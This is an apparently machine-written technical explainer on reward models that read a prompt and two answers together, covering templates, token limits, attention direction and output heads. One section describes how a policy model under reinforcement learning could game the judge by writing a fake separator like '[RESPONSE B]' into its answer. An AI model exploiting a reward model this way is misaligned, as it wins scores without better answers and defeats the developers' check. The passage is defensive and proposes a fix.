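# Reward models that read two answers together, and how their templates and output heads shape what they learn

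## What is a reward model, and what changes when it reads both answers at once?

A reward model is a neural network that predicts how people would judge text written by a language model. Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers of chat systems train a reward model on a limited number of human judgments, then use it to judge answers that no person will read. Most reward models are *separate-scoring*, meaning they take the prompt with one answer at a time and return a number for that answer. A *joint* reward model takes the prompt and two answers in one sequence and returns a judgment of the pair.

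Both kinds of reward model learn from preference data. Each record holds a prompt, two answers and a note of which answer a person chose. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) used about 64,000 records in which raters picked the better of two summaries of the same Reddit post. Developers ask for choices rather than grades because, as *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) notes, raters often struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to choose between two options. Even so, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two reasonable raters may disagree, and that a rater may reward a confident tone when the answer is wrong. A reward model that fits such data perfectly would predict the raters' choices, including their mistakes.

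The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several candidate answers, to label new pairs of answers when human labels cost too much, and to compare versions of a chatbot. A production system may need both a model that scores each answer separately and one that reads two answers together. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained one of each, both starting from Llama 3.1 70B, for the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team used the separate scores to guide reinforcement learning, and used both models to count wins when evaluating a new version. Adding the second model was partly a guard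 against reward hacking, where a language model learns to get higher scores without writing better answers.

### How a language model becomes a judge

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the standard architecture, computes a vector called the *hidden state* at each token position and refines it layer by layer, using attention to carry information between positions. The last layer is the *head*. In an ordinary language model, the head turns a hidden state into a number, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and these logits become the probabilities of the next token. To turn the model into a judge, a developer can replace the head with a much smaller one that returns a score, or keep the head and look up the probability of a word chosen in advance, such as "A".

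The network receives only a string of tokens, so the developer inserts the prompt and answers into a *template*, which is fixed text and marker tokens that show where the prompt stops and an answer begins. When the string contains two answers, the template also has to mark which is which.

A reward model's architecture determines how much the two answers can affect each other's hidden states. In an *encoder* such as RoBERTa, attention runs in both directions, so the hidden state at any position can draw on every token. In a *causal decoder*, the design behind Llama and most chat models, each position can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. If a causal decoder reads the prompt, then answer a, then answer b, it computes a's hidden states without any information about b, but b's hidden states can reflect a comparison with a. Only the last token of b and any positions after it can draw on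 both full answers.

### Separate scores and the Bradley-Terry model

Preference data contain no scores, only choices, so a separate-scoring model needs an assumption that links the two. Nearly everyone uses the model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out as follows: each item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. If we write each strength as e raised to a score r, the formula for answers a and b to a prompt x becomes

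P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training looks for the network weights that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising this loss, averaged over the data:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x,chosen) − r(x,rejected)).

Suppose the network scores answer a at 1.5 and answer b at 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers a is sigmoid(1), or about 0.73. If the rater chose a, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the rater chose b, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap has size 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the correction is larger when the prediction is further off.

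Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would have given the same probability and the same loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training as logistic regression on score differences and concludes that a raw score is not an absolute measure of quality. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt does not change the fit to the comparisons, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt.

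The default implementation is a *sequence classifier*, a language model whose word-predicting head is replaced by a small layer with one or a few outputs per sequence. In the version Lambert describes, this layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the entries in the hidden state at the last non-padding token. During training, the network processes the prompt with the chosen answer and, separately, the prompt with the rejected answer, using the same weights. The two answers are compared only in the loss, which subtracts one score from the other. After training, this subtraction is no longer needed, so the model can score a single answer.

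### Two meanings of "pairwise"

A joint model moves the meeting point from the loss into the input. It computes one function f(x,a,b) of the whole triple, and the prediction becomes

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(f(x,a,b)).

Here f is the *log-odds* that the rater prefers a, which is the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of that preference. An output of 1 again means p is about 0.73, but the model doesn't have to compute a separate score for a or b.

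The training loss is the same as for any yes-or-no classifier. Nie and colleagues randomly place the better answer first or second and set the target to 1 or 0 accordingly. This shuffling is essential because, if the chosen answer always came first, a network could push the loss towards zero by returning a large positive number for every input. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, write the joint loss more compactly as −log sigmoid(f(x,chosen,rejected)), which would have this problem if implemented literally.

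The vocabulary in this literature is confusing because "pairwise" can describe the loss or the input. Lambert uses "Bradley-Terry pairwise model" for a model that scores each answer separately and is trained with a loss computed on pairs of scores. Ye and colleagues use "pairwise" for a model whose input contains both answers. Nie and colleagues call both of their models Bradley-Terry reward models, although their joint model does not make the Bradley-Terry assumption. A model that scores answers separately also doesn't need a pairwise loss. Zhao and colleagues trained one by labelling each preferred summary "Good" and each rejected one "Bad", and used the probability of "Good" as the score.

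Some joint models return two numbers, one for each answer, that look just like separate scores, so counting the outputs doesn't show whether a model is joint. A better test is to hold one answer fixed and replace the other. If the fixed answer's number can change, the model is joint.

### What the joint form allows

A joint model can reproduce Bradley-Terry exactly by computing f(x,a,b) = r(x,a) − r(x,b). *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats Bradley-Terry as a special case of a general log-odds score. Under Bradley-Terry, log-odds must add up along a chain of comparisons, because r(b) cancels when we add r(a) − r(b) to r(b) − r(c). If a beats b with probability 0.73 and b beats c with probability 0.73, each comparison has log-odds of about 1, so the log-odds of a over c must be about 2, which is a probability of 0.88. A joint model doesn't have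 this constraint, so it could return 0.6 or even 0.4 for a over c.

A joint model's ability to represent circular preferences can be useful even when every rater is consistent. Suppose three people rank three answers. Ann ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*; Ben ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*; and Cleo ranks them *c*, *a*, *b*. Two of the three prefer *a* to *b*, two prefer *b* to *c*, and two prefer *c* to *a*. A joint model can output 2/3 for each of these comparisons. No set of separate scores can, since *a* would have to score above *b*, *b* above *c*, and *c* above *a*. If the data cover the three pairs equally, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 1/2 for every comparison. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that a population's average preferences can be circular even when no individual's are.

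Uneven data make the separate scores less accurate. Suppose the raters in the example compared a with b and b with c, but never c with a. Bradley-Terry fits both sets of choices perfectly and then predicts that a beats c with probability 0.8, when only one person in three prefers a. Munos and colleagues note that, in general, an answer's learned score depends on the distribution of answers it was compared with in training, whereas the correct output of a joint model for a given pair does not. The joint model still has to extrapolate to pairs unlike those in its data, but it isn't forced into a particular wrong prediction.

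It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Munos and colleagues themselves call human intransitivity a subject of longstanding research, and Dong and colleagues, who trained both kinds of model, regard Bradley-Terry as an imperfect but useful approximation. When answers are scored separately, preferences can never form a circle, and the winner doesn't depend on which answer comes first. A joint model guarantees neither, so it may produce circles where people's preferences have none, or pick a different winner when the order of the answers is swapped. It also can't evaluate an answer without another to compare it to.

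### Where the idea came from

In *PairReranker* (December 2022), Jiang, Lin and Ren made an early case for joint reading. They wanted to improve summarisation and translation, where a model's first choice of output is often not the best it can produce. On a set of news articles, one summariser's top output scored 21.48 on ROUGE-2, a measure of overlap with a human-written summary, while a perfect chooser among its top 15 outputs would have reached 27.74. Earlier rerankers had scored each candidate alone. Because candidates from one model tend to look very much alike, Jiang and colleagues argued that a network would pick up the subtle differences better if attention could run directly between the two texts, so they fed the source and both candidates to a single encoder. Their case for joint reading hardly mentions circular preferences.

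*SLiC-HF* followed in May 2023 and applied the joint input to human choices. Its "ranking model", an 11-billion-parameter T5 (a text-to-text transformer), took a document and two summaries and output "A" or "B". Zhao and colleagues gave a somewhat different reason for the design. The raters had judged summaries by comparing two at a time, so a model that also compares is closer to the task that produced the data.

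A month later, *LLM-BLENDER* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) applied the PairReranker design to instruction-following, where it had to choose among the outputs of 11 open language models. The paper makes the contrast between f(x,a) and f(x,a,b) explicit, and classes the reward model of InstructGPT, OpenAI's RLHF-trained predecessor of ChatGPT, as a separate scorer. It also sharpens the argument for reading two answers together. When every candidate comes from a capable model, one may be only marginally better than another, and two short answers can differ by a few words yet differ greatly in helpfulness or harm. The paper adds that even people find it hard to gauge quality without a direct comparison.

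This claim is about what is easy to learn, which is a separate question from what separate scores can represent. The training labels in *PairReranker* illustrate the difference. They came from automatic metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU rather than from people, and each metric gives every candidate its own number. For any one source text and metric, the labels therefore agree with a single ranking, which separate scores could have represented without loss. If joint reading helped there, it was because the candidates were easier to compare side by side. The size of the benefit has to be measured, and early results disagree. Zhao and colleagues measured an advantage of about two percentage points on human choices, while Ye and colleagues found no significant difference on the human choices they tested.

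## How are the prompt and the two answers written as one sequence?

The template of a joint reward model has to separate the prompt and the two answers, and the full sequence has to fit within the network's token limit. Some developers add new tokens to the vocabulary to mark the boundaries. Others use ordinary words, which appeared in the network's earlier training but may also appear inside an answer.

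### New tokens as separators

In *PairReranker*, Jiang and colleagues put one special token before the source text, another before the first candidate and a third before the second. PairRM, a reward model with 0.4 billion parameters that they later trained on six preference datasets, works the same way. Here is a short input, with the special tokens described in round brackets:

> (source marker) What is the capital of Australia? (end of text) (candidate 1 marker) Canberra. (end of text) (candidate 2 marker) Sydney. (end of text)

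LLM-Blender, the project that distributes PairRM, publishes code that builds this sequence. The code adds the source marker to the prompt and tokenizes the result, then does the same for each answer with its own marker. It joins the three token lists and pads the sequence to 2,048 tokens. Because each text is tokenized separately, a tokenizer with the usual settings will add an opening and a closing token to all three. The layout printed in the 2023 paper has only one opening token, at the start, so a developer who rebuilt the input from the paper would get a slightly different sequence.

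A language model stores a vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. PairRM adds its markers to the vocabulary of DeBERTa, the encoder it started from, and Hugging Face's *PairRM* page lists a small file of added tokens. Pretraining can't have given these markers any meaning, so the model has to learn it during preference training. That is not much to learn, since there are only three new vectors and every training example contains all three markers. But the markers have to do more than show where the prompt and answers begin, because PairRM computes its verdict from the hidden states at those positions.

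### Ordinary words as separators

Zhao and colleagues left the vocabulary alone. Since T5 is a text-to-text model, they wrote the comparison as text too. An input in the style of *SLiC-HF* would be:

> [CONTEXT] My flatmate eats my food and denies it, so I have started labelling everything. [SUMMARY A] Flatmate steals food and lies about it. [SUMMARY B] I label things.

The target output here is "A". Swapping the two summaries changes the target to "B". The separate-scoring model in the same paper has a matching template with [CONTEXT] and a single [SUMMARY], so the two formats differ little apart from the second answer. The paper's diagram has the labels in capitals but its running text has "[Context]", and a tokenizer will generally turn those into different tokens, so anyone reproducing the format has to choose between them.

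Stanford NLP had released a model with a similar template by February 2023, three months before *SLiC-HF*, as the edit history of Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-flan-t5-large* (2023) shows. It has 780 million parameters and started from FLAN-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. The model card, Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-Large*, prescribes this form, with blank lines between the parts and no line breaks inside them:

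> POST: What is the capital of Australia? RESPONSE A: Canberra. RESPONSE B: Sydney. Which response is better? RESPONSE

The model then supplies the missing letter. The same template can also score one answer alone, if the user puts a full stop where the second answer would go and takes the probability of "A" as the score. Stanford NLP found that choosing between two answers by comparing two such scores lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point on average, so this model seems to gain little from having both answers in its input.

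Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, also ended their template in mid-sentence. They needed an artificial rater for experiments on training methods, and made one from Pythia-2.8b, a causal decoder with 2.8 billion parameters and no chat training. Their template puts the word "Human" and a colon before the prompt, and continues:

> Candidate Response A: Canberra. Candidate Response B: Sydney. The better answer is Candidate Response

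The next token, "A" or "B", completes the sentence. This suits a model trained only to continue text, because few continuations other than a letter make sense there, and both letters have already appeared after the same two words. Zhang and Ranganath trained on every pair in both orders and report an accuracy of 68.8% per row. A row is one pair in one order, so a pair that the judge gets right in only one order counts as one success and one failure. The figure doesn't show whether the closing sentence helped. Testing that would require a comparison with the same judge trained on a different template.

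### A template inside a chat template

A model that has already had chat training comes with a chat template of its own, which marks who is speaking in each turn. Dong and colleagues had to fit their comparison into the one belonging to Llama 3. The code that they publish under the name RLHFlow does this in three steps:

1. It flattens the conversation so far into plain text, with a simple label before each message to show whether the user or the assistant wrote it.
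2. It inserts that text and the two answers into a string much like the one in *SLiC-HF*, with [CONTEXT], [RESPONSE A] and [RESPONSE B] as separators.
3. It wraps the whole string in Llama 3's chat template as a single message from a user.

With the special tokens and the plain label in round brackets, the example becomes:

> (start of a user's turn) [CONTEXT] (plain user label) What is the capital of Australia? [RESPONSE A] Canberra. [RESPONSE B] Sydney. (end of the user's turn)

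The outer wrapping puts the comparison in the place of a user's request and the verdict in the place of Llama 3's reply. RLHFlow doesn't explain why the inner conversation needs different labels, but it is probably because the real chat markers would make the model process the history as earlier turns in which it was the assistant, rather than as text that a user has pasted in.

In the flattening step, RLHFlow's plain template ignores the role recorded with each message and assigns roles by position, so the first message is labeled as the user's, the second as the assistant's, and so on. Many chat records start with a system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The template would label that message as the user's and mislabel every message after it. The developer has to remove the system message first or merge it with the user's opening message.

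Dong and colleagues point out that, besides separators, the plain-text format could include a detailed rubric for the judge to apply, though they left this for future work.

### When an answer contains a separator

Ordinary words have a clear advantage at the start of training because the network already has embeddings for them, and its pretraining text contains many passages that introduce options as A and B and later refer to them by letter. A phrase such as "Candidate Response A" takes several tokens where PairRM uses one, but the difference is small compared with the length of two full answers.

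Labels made of ordinary words are hard to distinguish from the text of an answer. Suppose the first answer in the example above were "Canberra. [RESPONSE B] I don't know." The second answer would then seem to begin in two places, and the network might mistake the weak, invented reply for the real second answer. A person would rarely write this by accident, but in reinforcement learning a language model tries many variations and keeps the ones that score well, so it could find this trick without anyone intending it. A more natural label, such as "Response B:", may well appear innocently at the start of a line when a prompt asks for a critique of two drafts.

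New marker tokens make accidents of this kind very unlikely, because nobody writes those strings in ordinary prose, but someone could still put one in an answer deliberately. LLM-Blender's code joins each marker to the text as a string before tokenization, so the tokenizer has to recognise the marker by its spelling and would normally recognise the same spelling inside an answer. RLHFlow's code has the same vulnerability with Llama 3's chat markers, since it also assembles the complete string before tokenizing it. A safer program would tokenize the answers with this recognition switched off and insert the markers by their token IDs.

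### Fitting two answers into a fixed length

Both answers have to share one sequence, so a joint model runs out of room sooner than a separate-scoring model with the same limit. PairRM's limit is 2,048 tokens. LLM-Blender's code first cuts the prompt to 1,224 tokens if it is longer than that, then subtracts the prompt's actual length from 2,048 and gives each answer half of the remainder:

room per answer = (2,048 − prompt length) / 2, rounded down.

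| Prompt length in tokens | Room for each answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 974 |
| 300 | 874 |
| 800 | 624 |
| 1,224 or more | 412 |

A separate-scoring model with the same limit and a 300-token prompt could read an answer of 1,748 tokens. The lengths in the table include the markers and any opening and closing tokens, so the text itself must be slightly shorter.

The split does not depend on how long the answers are. If the prompt has 300 tokens and the answers have 100 and 1,200, the longer answer gets only 874 and loses 326 tokens, while the last 774 positions in the sequence hold only padding. The judge then compares a complete short answer with an unfinished long one. Unless the tokenizer is configured differently, truncation removes the end of the text, where a long answer tends to have its conclusion. An overlong prompt also loses its end, which is often where the question is.

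These limits were much higher than those of the previous version of the ranker, which, according to *LLM-Blender*, allowed 128 tokens for the source and 128 for each candidate, or 384 in all. That was enough for the typical record in the dataset Jiang and colleagues assembled for that paper, where the average instruction was 20 tokens long and the average output 66, but it would be too little for most of what people now ask of a chatbot.

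Stanford NLP set a different priority for SteamSHP, which takes at most 512 tokens. The card advises users to shorten the prompt as much as possible and leave the answers alone. The developers did the same with their training data, because the training loss failed to converge when inputs ran over the limit. They aimed for 500 tokens to leave room for changes to the template, but some examples didn't fit even with a shortened prompt. In testing, only 18,621 of the 20,753 available pairs could be made short enough, so SteamSHP's average accuracy of 72.0% excludes the longest pairs, about a tenth of the test data.

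Neither rule is safe for every use. Shortening the prompt may remove the requirement that separates a good answer from a bad one, such as "in under 50 words", and shortening an answer may remove the mistake that should make it lose. The effect on accuracy depends on the data. Zhang and Ranganath trained their judge with 511 tokens of input and one for the label. A limit of 1,024 gave the same accuracy, so they kept the shorter one to save computation. Perhaps few of their pairs were long, or the first few hundred tokens were usually enough to decide.

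For Llama 3, Dong and colleagues packed their training examples end to end into blocks of 3,072 tokens, so a prompt and two answers that together exceed this don't fit in one block. RLHFlow's sample code for using the finished model sets no limit on length, so the user has to manage it.

### Conversations with several turns

In RLHFlow's format, the two answers are alternative replies to the last message of a shared conversation. That conversation goes into the context once, before the answers.

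PairRM can also compare two whole conversations if they have the same number of turns and identical user messages. LLM-Blender's code takes the user's messages and puts a numbered slot after each one, where the assistant's reply would go. It then adds an opening instruction to fill in the slots, and the result is the source text. Each candidate is a numbered list of replies. For example, if a user asks for the capital of Australia and then asks when that city was founded, the source text contains both questions, each followed by its slot. The first candidate might be "Response 1: Canberra. Response 2: 1913." and the second "Response 1: Sydney. Response 2: 1788." PairRM returns one verdict on all the replies together.

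Requiring identical user messages excludes most real conversations, because people react to what they have just read. The format suits tests that send a fixed script of questions to several chatbots. Length is also more restricted, because all the replies in a conversation share the token limit for a single answer. If the user's messages and the slots take up 300 tokens, ten replies have 874 tokens between them, or about 87 each. When only the final reply differs, putting the shared history in the source text and comparing just the last replies would use fewer tokens.

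### What each answer can draw on from the other

Two templates that look alike can differ in which tokens can attend to each other, depending on whether attention runs in one direction or both. PairRM is an encoder, so its attention runs in both. If each answer is 200 tokens long, every attention head in every layer has 40,000 possible links from the first answer to the second and another 40,000 from the second to the first. The prompt's hidden states can also change with the answers. LLM-Blender attributes PairRM's accuracy to this two-way attention and to the quality and size of the training data, but the model card has no experiment that separates the two.

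*SLiC-HF* and SteamSHP use T5, whose encoder, like PairRM, reads the whole template with attention running both ways. T5's decoder then writes the label and can attend to every position the encoder has processed.

RLHFlow's model and the Pythia judge are causal decoders, so only the 40,000 links from the second answer back to the first remain. The second answer's hidden states can encode that it contradicts the first or repeats it at greater length. The first answer's states can't encode anything about the second, so the two answers are treated unequally even before training.

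Because of the same restriction, tokens placed after both answers give the network positions at which it can process the complete pair. In the Pythia judge, these tokens form the phrase "The better answer is Candidate Response". In RLHFlow's layout, the chat marker that closes the user's turn serves the same purpose.

One-way attention saves computation when one answer is compared with several others. As long as the prompt and first answer stay the same, a causal decoder can store its computations for them and process only the new second answer and the end of the template. An encoder has to process the whole sequence again for each pair, because a change anywhere in it can affect all the hidden states. Jiang and colleagues point out that an encoder's comparison can still change when the two answers swap places, because the network also receives information about each token's position.

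## How is a preference read out of the sequence?

After a transformer processes a prompt and two answers, it has one hidden state per token, often thousands in all. A joint reward model has to reduce these to a single preference. PairRM computes its preference from the hidden states of the marker tokens in front of the prompt and each answer. Many other models use the hidden state of the last token, or the probability of a label such as "A". Using a label's probability is mathematically the same as putting a small linear layer on the last token's hidden state, except for the layer's initial weights.

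### Hidden states at the markers

Jiang and colleagues take three hidden states, one from each marker. Call them h_x for the prompt, h_a for the first answer and h_b for the second. They join h_x and h_a end to end and pass the result through a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that computes weighted sums with a nonlinear function in between. The same MLP, written g here, then processes h_x joined to h_b. The verdict is the difference between the two results:

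s_a = g(h_x, h_a)

s_b = g(h_x, h_b)

f = s_a − s_b

Either score, s_a or s_b, can change when only the other answer changes, because attention has already carried information between the answers.

The nonlinear function in g lets the prompt's state, h_x, affect the verdict. If g were a weighted sum, h_x would add the same amount to both scores and cancel in the subtraction, so the verdict would depend only on h_a and h_b. With a nonlinear g, h_x can change how much a feature of an answer counts. For example, brevity might raise the score more when the prompt asks for a summary. An encoder can also carry this information to the answer markers through attention, so including h_x as an input to g may be partly redundant.

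In the 2023 version, g returns several numbers per answer, one for each automatic quality metric used as a training target, and the score is their average. A model trained only on human choices needs just one number. For each metric, the paper gives this loss:

loss = −z_a log sigmoid(s_a) − z_b log sigmoid(s_b),

where z is 1 for the better answer and 0 for the other. Each score has its own sigmoid, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss applies one sigmoid to the gap between two scores.

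As printed, this loss has a problem. The worse answer's term is multiplied by zero, so only the winner's score counts. A network could return 10 for every answer and bring the loss down to about 0.00005, with a gap of zero between any two answers. The formula is probably shorthand for ordinary binary cross-entropy, which also penalises a high score for the loser:

loss = −log sigmoid(s_winner) − log sigmoid(−s_loser).

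Suppose the network correctly ranks the two answers, scoring the winner 2 and the loser 1. The Bradley-Terry loss would be 0.31. Binary cross-entropy gives 0.13 for the winner and 1.31 for the loser, because it treats each score as the answer to a yes-or-no question ("is this the better one?") and the loser's score of 1 means "probably yes". To minimize this loss, the network has to give the winner a positive score and the loser a negative one.

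This also affects the size of the gap. If raters prefer a with probability 0.73, the ideal scores under binary cross-entropy are 1 for a and −1 for b, so the gap is 2. The sigmoid of that gap is 0.88, which overstates the preference. The sign of f would still give the right winner, but f would be twice the log-odds.

### Why this doesn't carry over to a causal decoder

PairRM places each marker before the text it summarises. This works in an encoder because attention runs in both directions, so a marker's hidden state can include information from the answer that follows it. Training only has to teach the network to gather at those positions the information the head uses.

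In a causal decoder, the marker before the first answer can attend only to the prompt, and the marker before the second answer can attend only to the prompt and the first answer. None of the three markers can attend to the second answer, so a verdict computed from them cannot depend on it. If the first answer were "Canberra", the model would return the same number whether the second answer was "Sydney", "Perth" or empty.

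A developer can fix this by reading later positions or by changing the attention. *Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2025), a thesis on models that label every token in a text, gets better labels from decoders by removing the causal restriction in some layers during fine-tuning and inference. The same change would in principle let PairRM's markers work in a decoder, but most developers of decoder-based judges read the end of the text instead.

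### A linear layer on the last token

The simplest head for the end of the text is one weighted sum of the last token's hidden state h:

f = w·h.

*Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), which fine-tunes very small models for multiple-choice questions, uses a head of this form to score each candidate answer. For Qwen3-0.6B, whose hidden states have 1,024 entries, the head adds 1,024 trainable numbers, while the word-predicting head it replaces has 1,024 for every token in the vocabulary.

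A joint model can use the same layer on a sequence that contains both answers, and f is then the log-odds that the first is better. Some classifiers return two numbers, w_1·h and w_2·h, and turn them into probabilities with a softmax, which divides the exponential of each number by the sum of both exponentials. The probability that the first answer is better is then sigmoid((w_1 − w_2)·h), so a single weight vector equal to w_1 − w_2 would give the same result.

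*Punching Above Their Weight* leaves out the bias term, a constant that many linear layers add to their output. When a model scores answers separately, this constant shifts both scores equally and cancels in the comparison. In a joint model with one output, it would be a fixed bonus or penalty for whichever answer comes first. Leaving it out removes this source of position bias, though others remain in the hidden state.

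### One score at the end of each answer

A causal decoder can also score each answer separately, using the hidden state at that answer's last token. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes such a reward model for questions about images and videos. The input is the prompt followed by all the answers, with a special separator token between answers. The separator always has the same token ID, so the code can find where each answer ends. The model takes the hidden state just before each separator, and at the end of the text for the last answer, and passes each state through the same two-layer MLP.

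The model accepts any number of answers that fit in the sequence. Training raises the best answer's score r relative to the others:

loss = −log( e^(r_best) / (sum of e^(r) over all the answers) ).

With two answers, this loss becomes −log sigmoid(r_best − r_other), the same formula as the Bradley-Terry loss. But the Bradley-Terry assumption doesn't hold, because a later answer's score can depend on the answers before it.

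The first answer's score, r_1, can't depend on the other answers, because the model reads the first answer before they appear. With two answers, the model can still represent any verdict, because r_2 can draw on all the text and take whatever value gives the right difference from r_1. But the model treats the answers unequally. In a set of four, it scores the first without any comparison and compares the fourth with the other three. Yang and colleagues shuffle the answers during training to discourage the model from favouring a position.

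Yang and colleagues tested the design on six benchmarks. Four involve picking the better of two answers, and the other two, which they built themselves, involve picking the best of four. They trained their main model from Molmo2-4B, a vision-language model with four billion parameters, on 436,000 preference records. It averaged 71.2%, above every other open model in the comparison and slightly above GPT-5 (69.5%), which they prompted to act as a judge.

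The more informative test compares the joint model with one that scores each answer separately, using the same starting model and a subset of 73,000 records. With Molmo2-4B, joint scoring averaged 64.8% and separate scoring 54.0%. With Qwen3-VL-4B, the averages were 65.1% and 63.0%. The Qwen model did better with separate scoring on all three sets of paired answers about images, by 2.3 to 4.1 points, and better with joint scoring on paired answers about videos and on both best-of-four tests, by 6.8 to 9.2 points.

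There are two reasons for caution about these figures. The joint model's loss could use records with more than two answers as a group, whereas the separate scorer's loss was pairwise, so the two models differed in more than their input. Also, five of the joint Qwen model's six scores are identical to those that Yang and colleagues list for their main Qwen model. The joint model may be that main model, in which case it isn't clear that the joint and separate versions were trained on the same data.

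The savings in computation are easier to interpret. A separate scorer reprocesses the video for every answer, while the joint model processes it once. With four answers to a question about a video, joint scoring was up to 3.9 times as fast. For images, where the answers make up more of the input, it was about twice as fast. When Yang and colleagues used both kinds of score in reinforcement learning, the joint scores raised Molmo2-4B's win rate on WildVision, a test of open-ended answers about images, from 54.6% to 60.2%, while the separate scores raised it to 55.8%.

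### Does the form of the head matter?

Yang and colleagues changed one part of the Molmo2-4B version at a time and trained each variant on the 73,000-record subset. The default uses the last token's state, an MLP with SiLU activation, and the loss given above.

| Variant | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Default | 64.8 |
| Mean of all the answer's hidden states | 64.6 |
| First and last states joined end to end | 63.4 |
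| First and last states added | 63.3 |
| First state minus last state | 62.7 |
| Linear head | 64.0 |
| MLP with ReLU | 64.0 |
| MLP with GeLU | 63.8 |
| MLP with SeLU | 63.2 |
| MLP with Tanh | 60.5 |
| Loss that fits the full ranking (Plackett-Luce) | 63.8 |

Most of these differences are small. The default MLP has about 2.6 million parameters and the linear head about 2,560, but their averages differ by 0.8 points. On the best-of-four image test, the MLP chose correctly 126 times out of 240 and the linear head 123. Yang and colleagues give no error bars, so a gap of this size could be chance. Tanh is the only clear failure, though it scored higher than any other head on two of the six benchmarks.

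All three variants that include the first token did slightly worse than the last token alone. This fits how a causal decoder works, since the first token's state contains almost nothing that could help judge the answer.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also compared the last state with the mean, using a model based on Llama 3.1 8B that scores each answer separately. The two versions showed similar trends, both on test data that resembled the training data and on test data that didn't.

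The head may matter more when the rest of the network is frozen. *IntelliAsk* (2026) describes a reward model for research questions in which only the heads on top of gpt-oss-20b are trained. A small transformer that processes the states of the last 50 output tokens did better than an MLP. This is plausible because a frozen network, unlike a trainable one, can't learn to collect useful information at the position the head reads. When that information stays spread over many tokens, a head that reads only one token or compresses them crudely will miss some of it.

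### Padding and the wrong token

A graphics processor handles several sequences together more efficiently than one at a time, but they must be the same length, so the code fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. Suppose a batch contains sequences of 700 and 500 tokens, and the code adds 200 padding tokens to the end of the shorter one. Code that always reads the state at position 700 gets the last token's state for the first sequence, but a padding token's state for the second.

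If the head reads a padding state, the program still returns a number without an error message. That state may contain some information about the text before it, but the head was never trained to use it. The score for a pair of answers can then depend on the length of the other sequences in the batch. A simple check is to score the same pair alone and in a batch with longer ones. The two scores should match, apart from tiny rounding differences.

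Searching for the first padding token and stepping back one position fixes this example but can fail in others. Many decoders have no dedicated padding token, so developers often reuse the end-of-text token for padding. If the template also puts that token after the prompt, as PairRM's layout does, the search stops there, before either answer. A causal decoder's score would then depend only on the prompt and would be the same for every pair of answers to it.

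*Punching Above Their Weight* reads the preference from the final non-padding token, which is the correct rule. The safest way to find that token is with the attention mask, which records which positions hold real text, because this works even if the padding token also appears in the text. Putting the padding at the start of each sequence also works, because the last position then always holds the end of the text.

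Reading the score at the wrong real token is just as serious. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained ordinary reward models, which score each answer separately, from seven base models and read their scores at the final token and halfway through each answer. At the final token, the better answer scored higher in 83.9% to 93.5% of pairs. Halfway through, it did so in only 48.0% to 60.1%, when guessing would give 50%.

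The drop is only partly due to half an answer containing less evidence than a whole one. When Nikulkov added loss terms that also train the earlier positions, halfway accuracy rose to between 57.6% and 88.9%, while final accuracy changed by less than a point. Half an answer often contained the evidence, but standard training applies the loss only at the last token and leaves the output elsewhere close to noise. *You Only Judge Once* can read scores in the middle of the sequence because it trains the model at those positions.

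### The probability of a label

Instead of adding a new head, a developer can keep the one that predicts words and compare the probabilities of two labels. If p_A is the probability that the next token is "A", and p_B that it is "B", the verdict is

P(a beats b) = p_A / (p_A + p_B).

Taking the probabilities preserves the strength of the preference, which would be lost if the model just wrote down the more likely letter.

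A language model's head stores an output vector for every token in the vocabulary. As Razin and colleagues set it out, each token's logit is the product of its output vector and the hidden state h. Writing u_A and u_B for the vectors of the two labels, and Z for the sum of the exponentials of all the logits in the vocabulary, we have

p_A = e^(u_A·h) / Z

p_B = e^(u_B·h) / Z

Z cancels when we divide p_A by p_A + p_B:

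P(a beats b) = e^(u_A·h) / (e^(u_A·h) + e^(u_B·h))

= 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B)·h))

= sigmoid((u_A − u_B)·h).

Subtracting the logit for "B" from the logit for "A" is equivalent to applying a linear head to the last token's hidden state with weights w = u_A − u_B, where u_A and u_B are the two tokens' unembedding vectors. If the logits are 2.1 for "A" and 0.9 for "B", the difference is 1.2, and the probability that A is preferred is sigmoid(1.2) ≈ 0.77. The logits of other tokens don't affect this result.

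*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression from the two logits and describes its loss as a Bradley-Terry loss with an added regularisation term. The name fits the formula but could mislead readers. The model computes both logits from one hidden state that depends on both answers, so neither logit has to represent the quality of one answer by itself.

Their regularisation term comes from label smoothing, which replaces the target of 1 for the correct label with 1 − ε and gives the other label ε. With d for the gap between the correct label's logit and the other one, the loss is

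loss = −log sigmoid(d) + ε·d.

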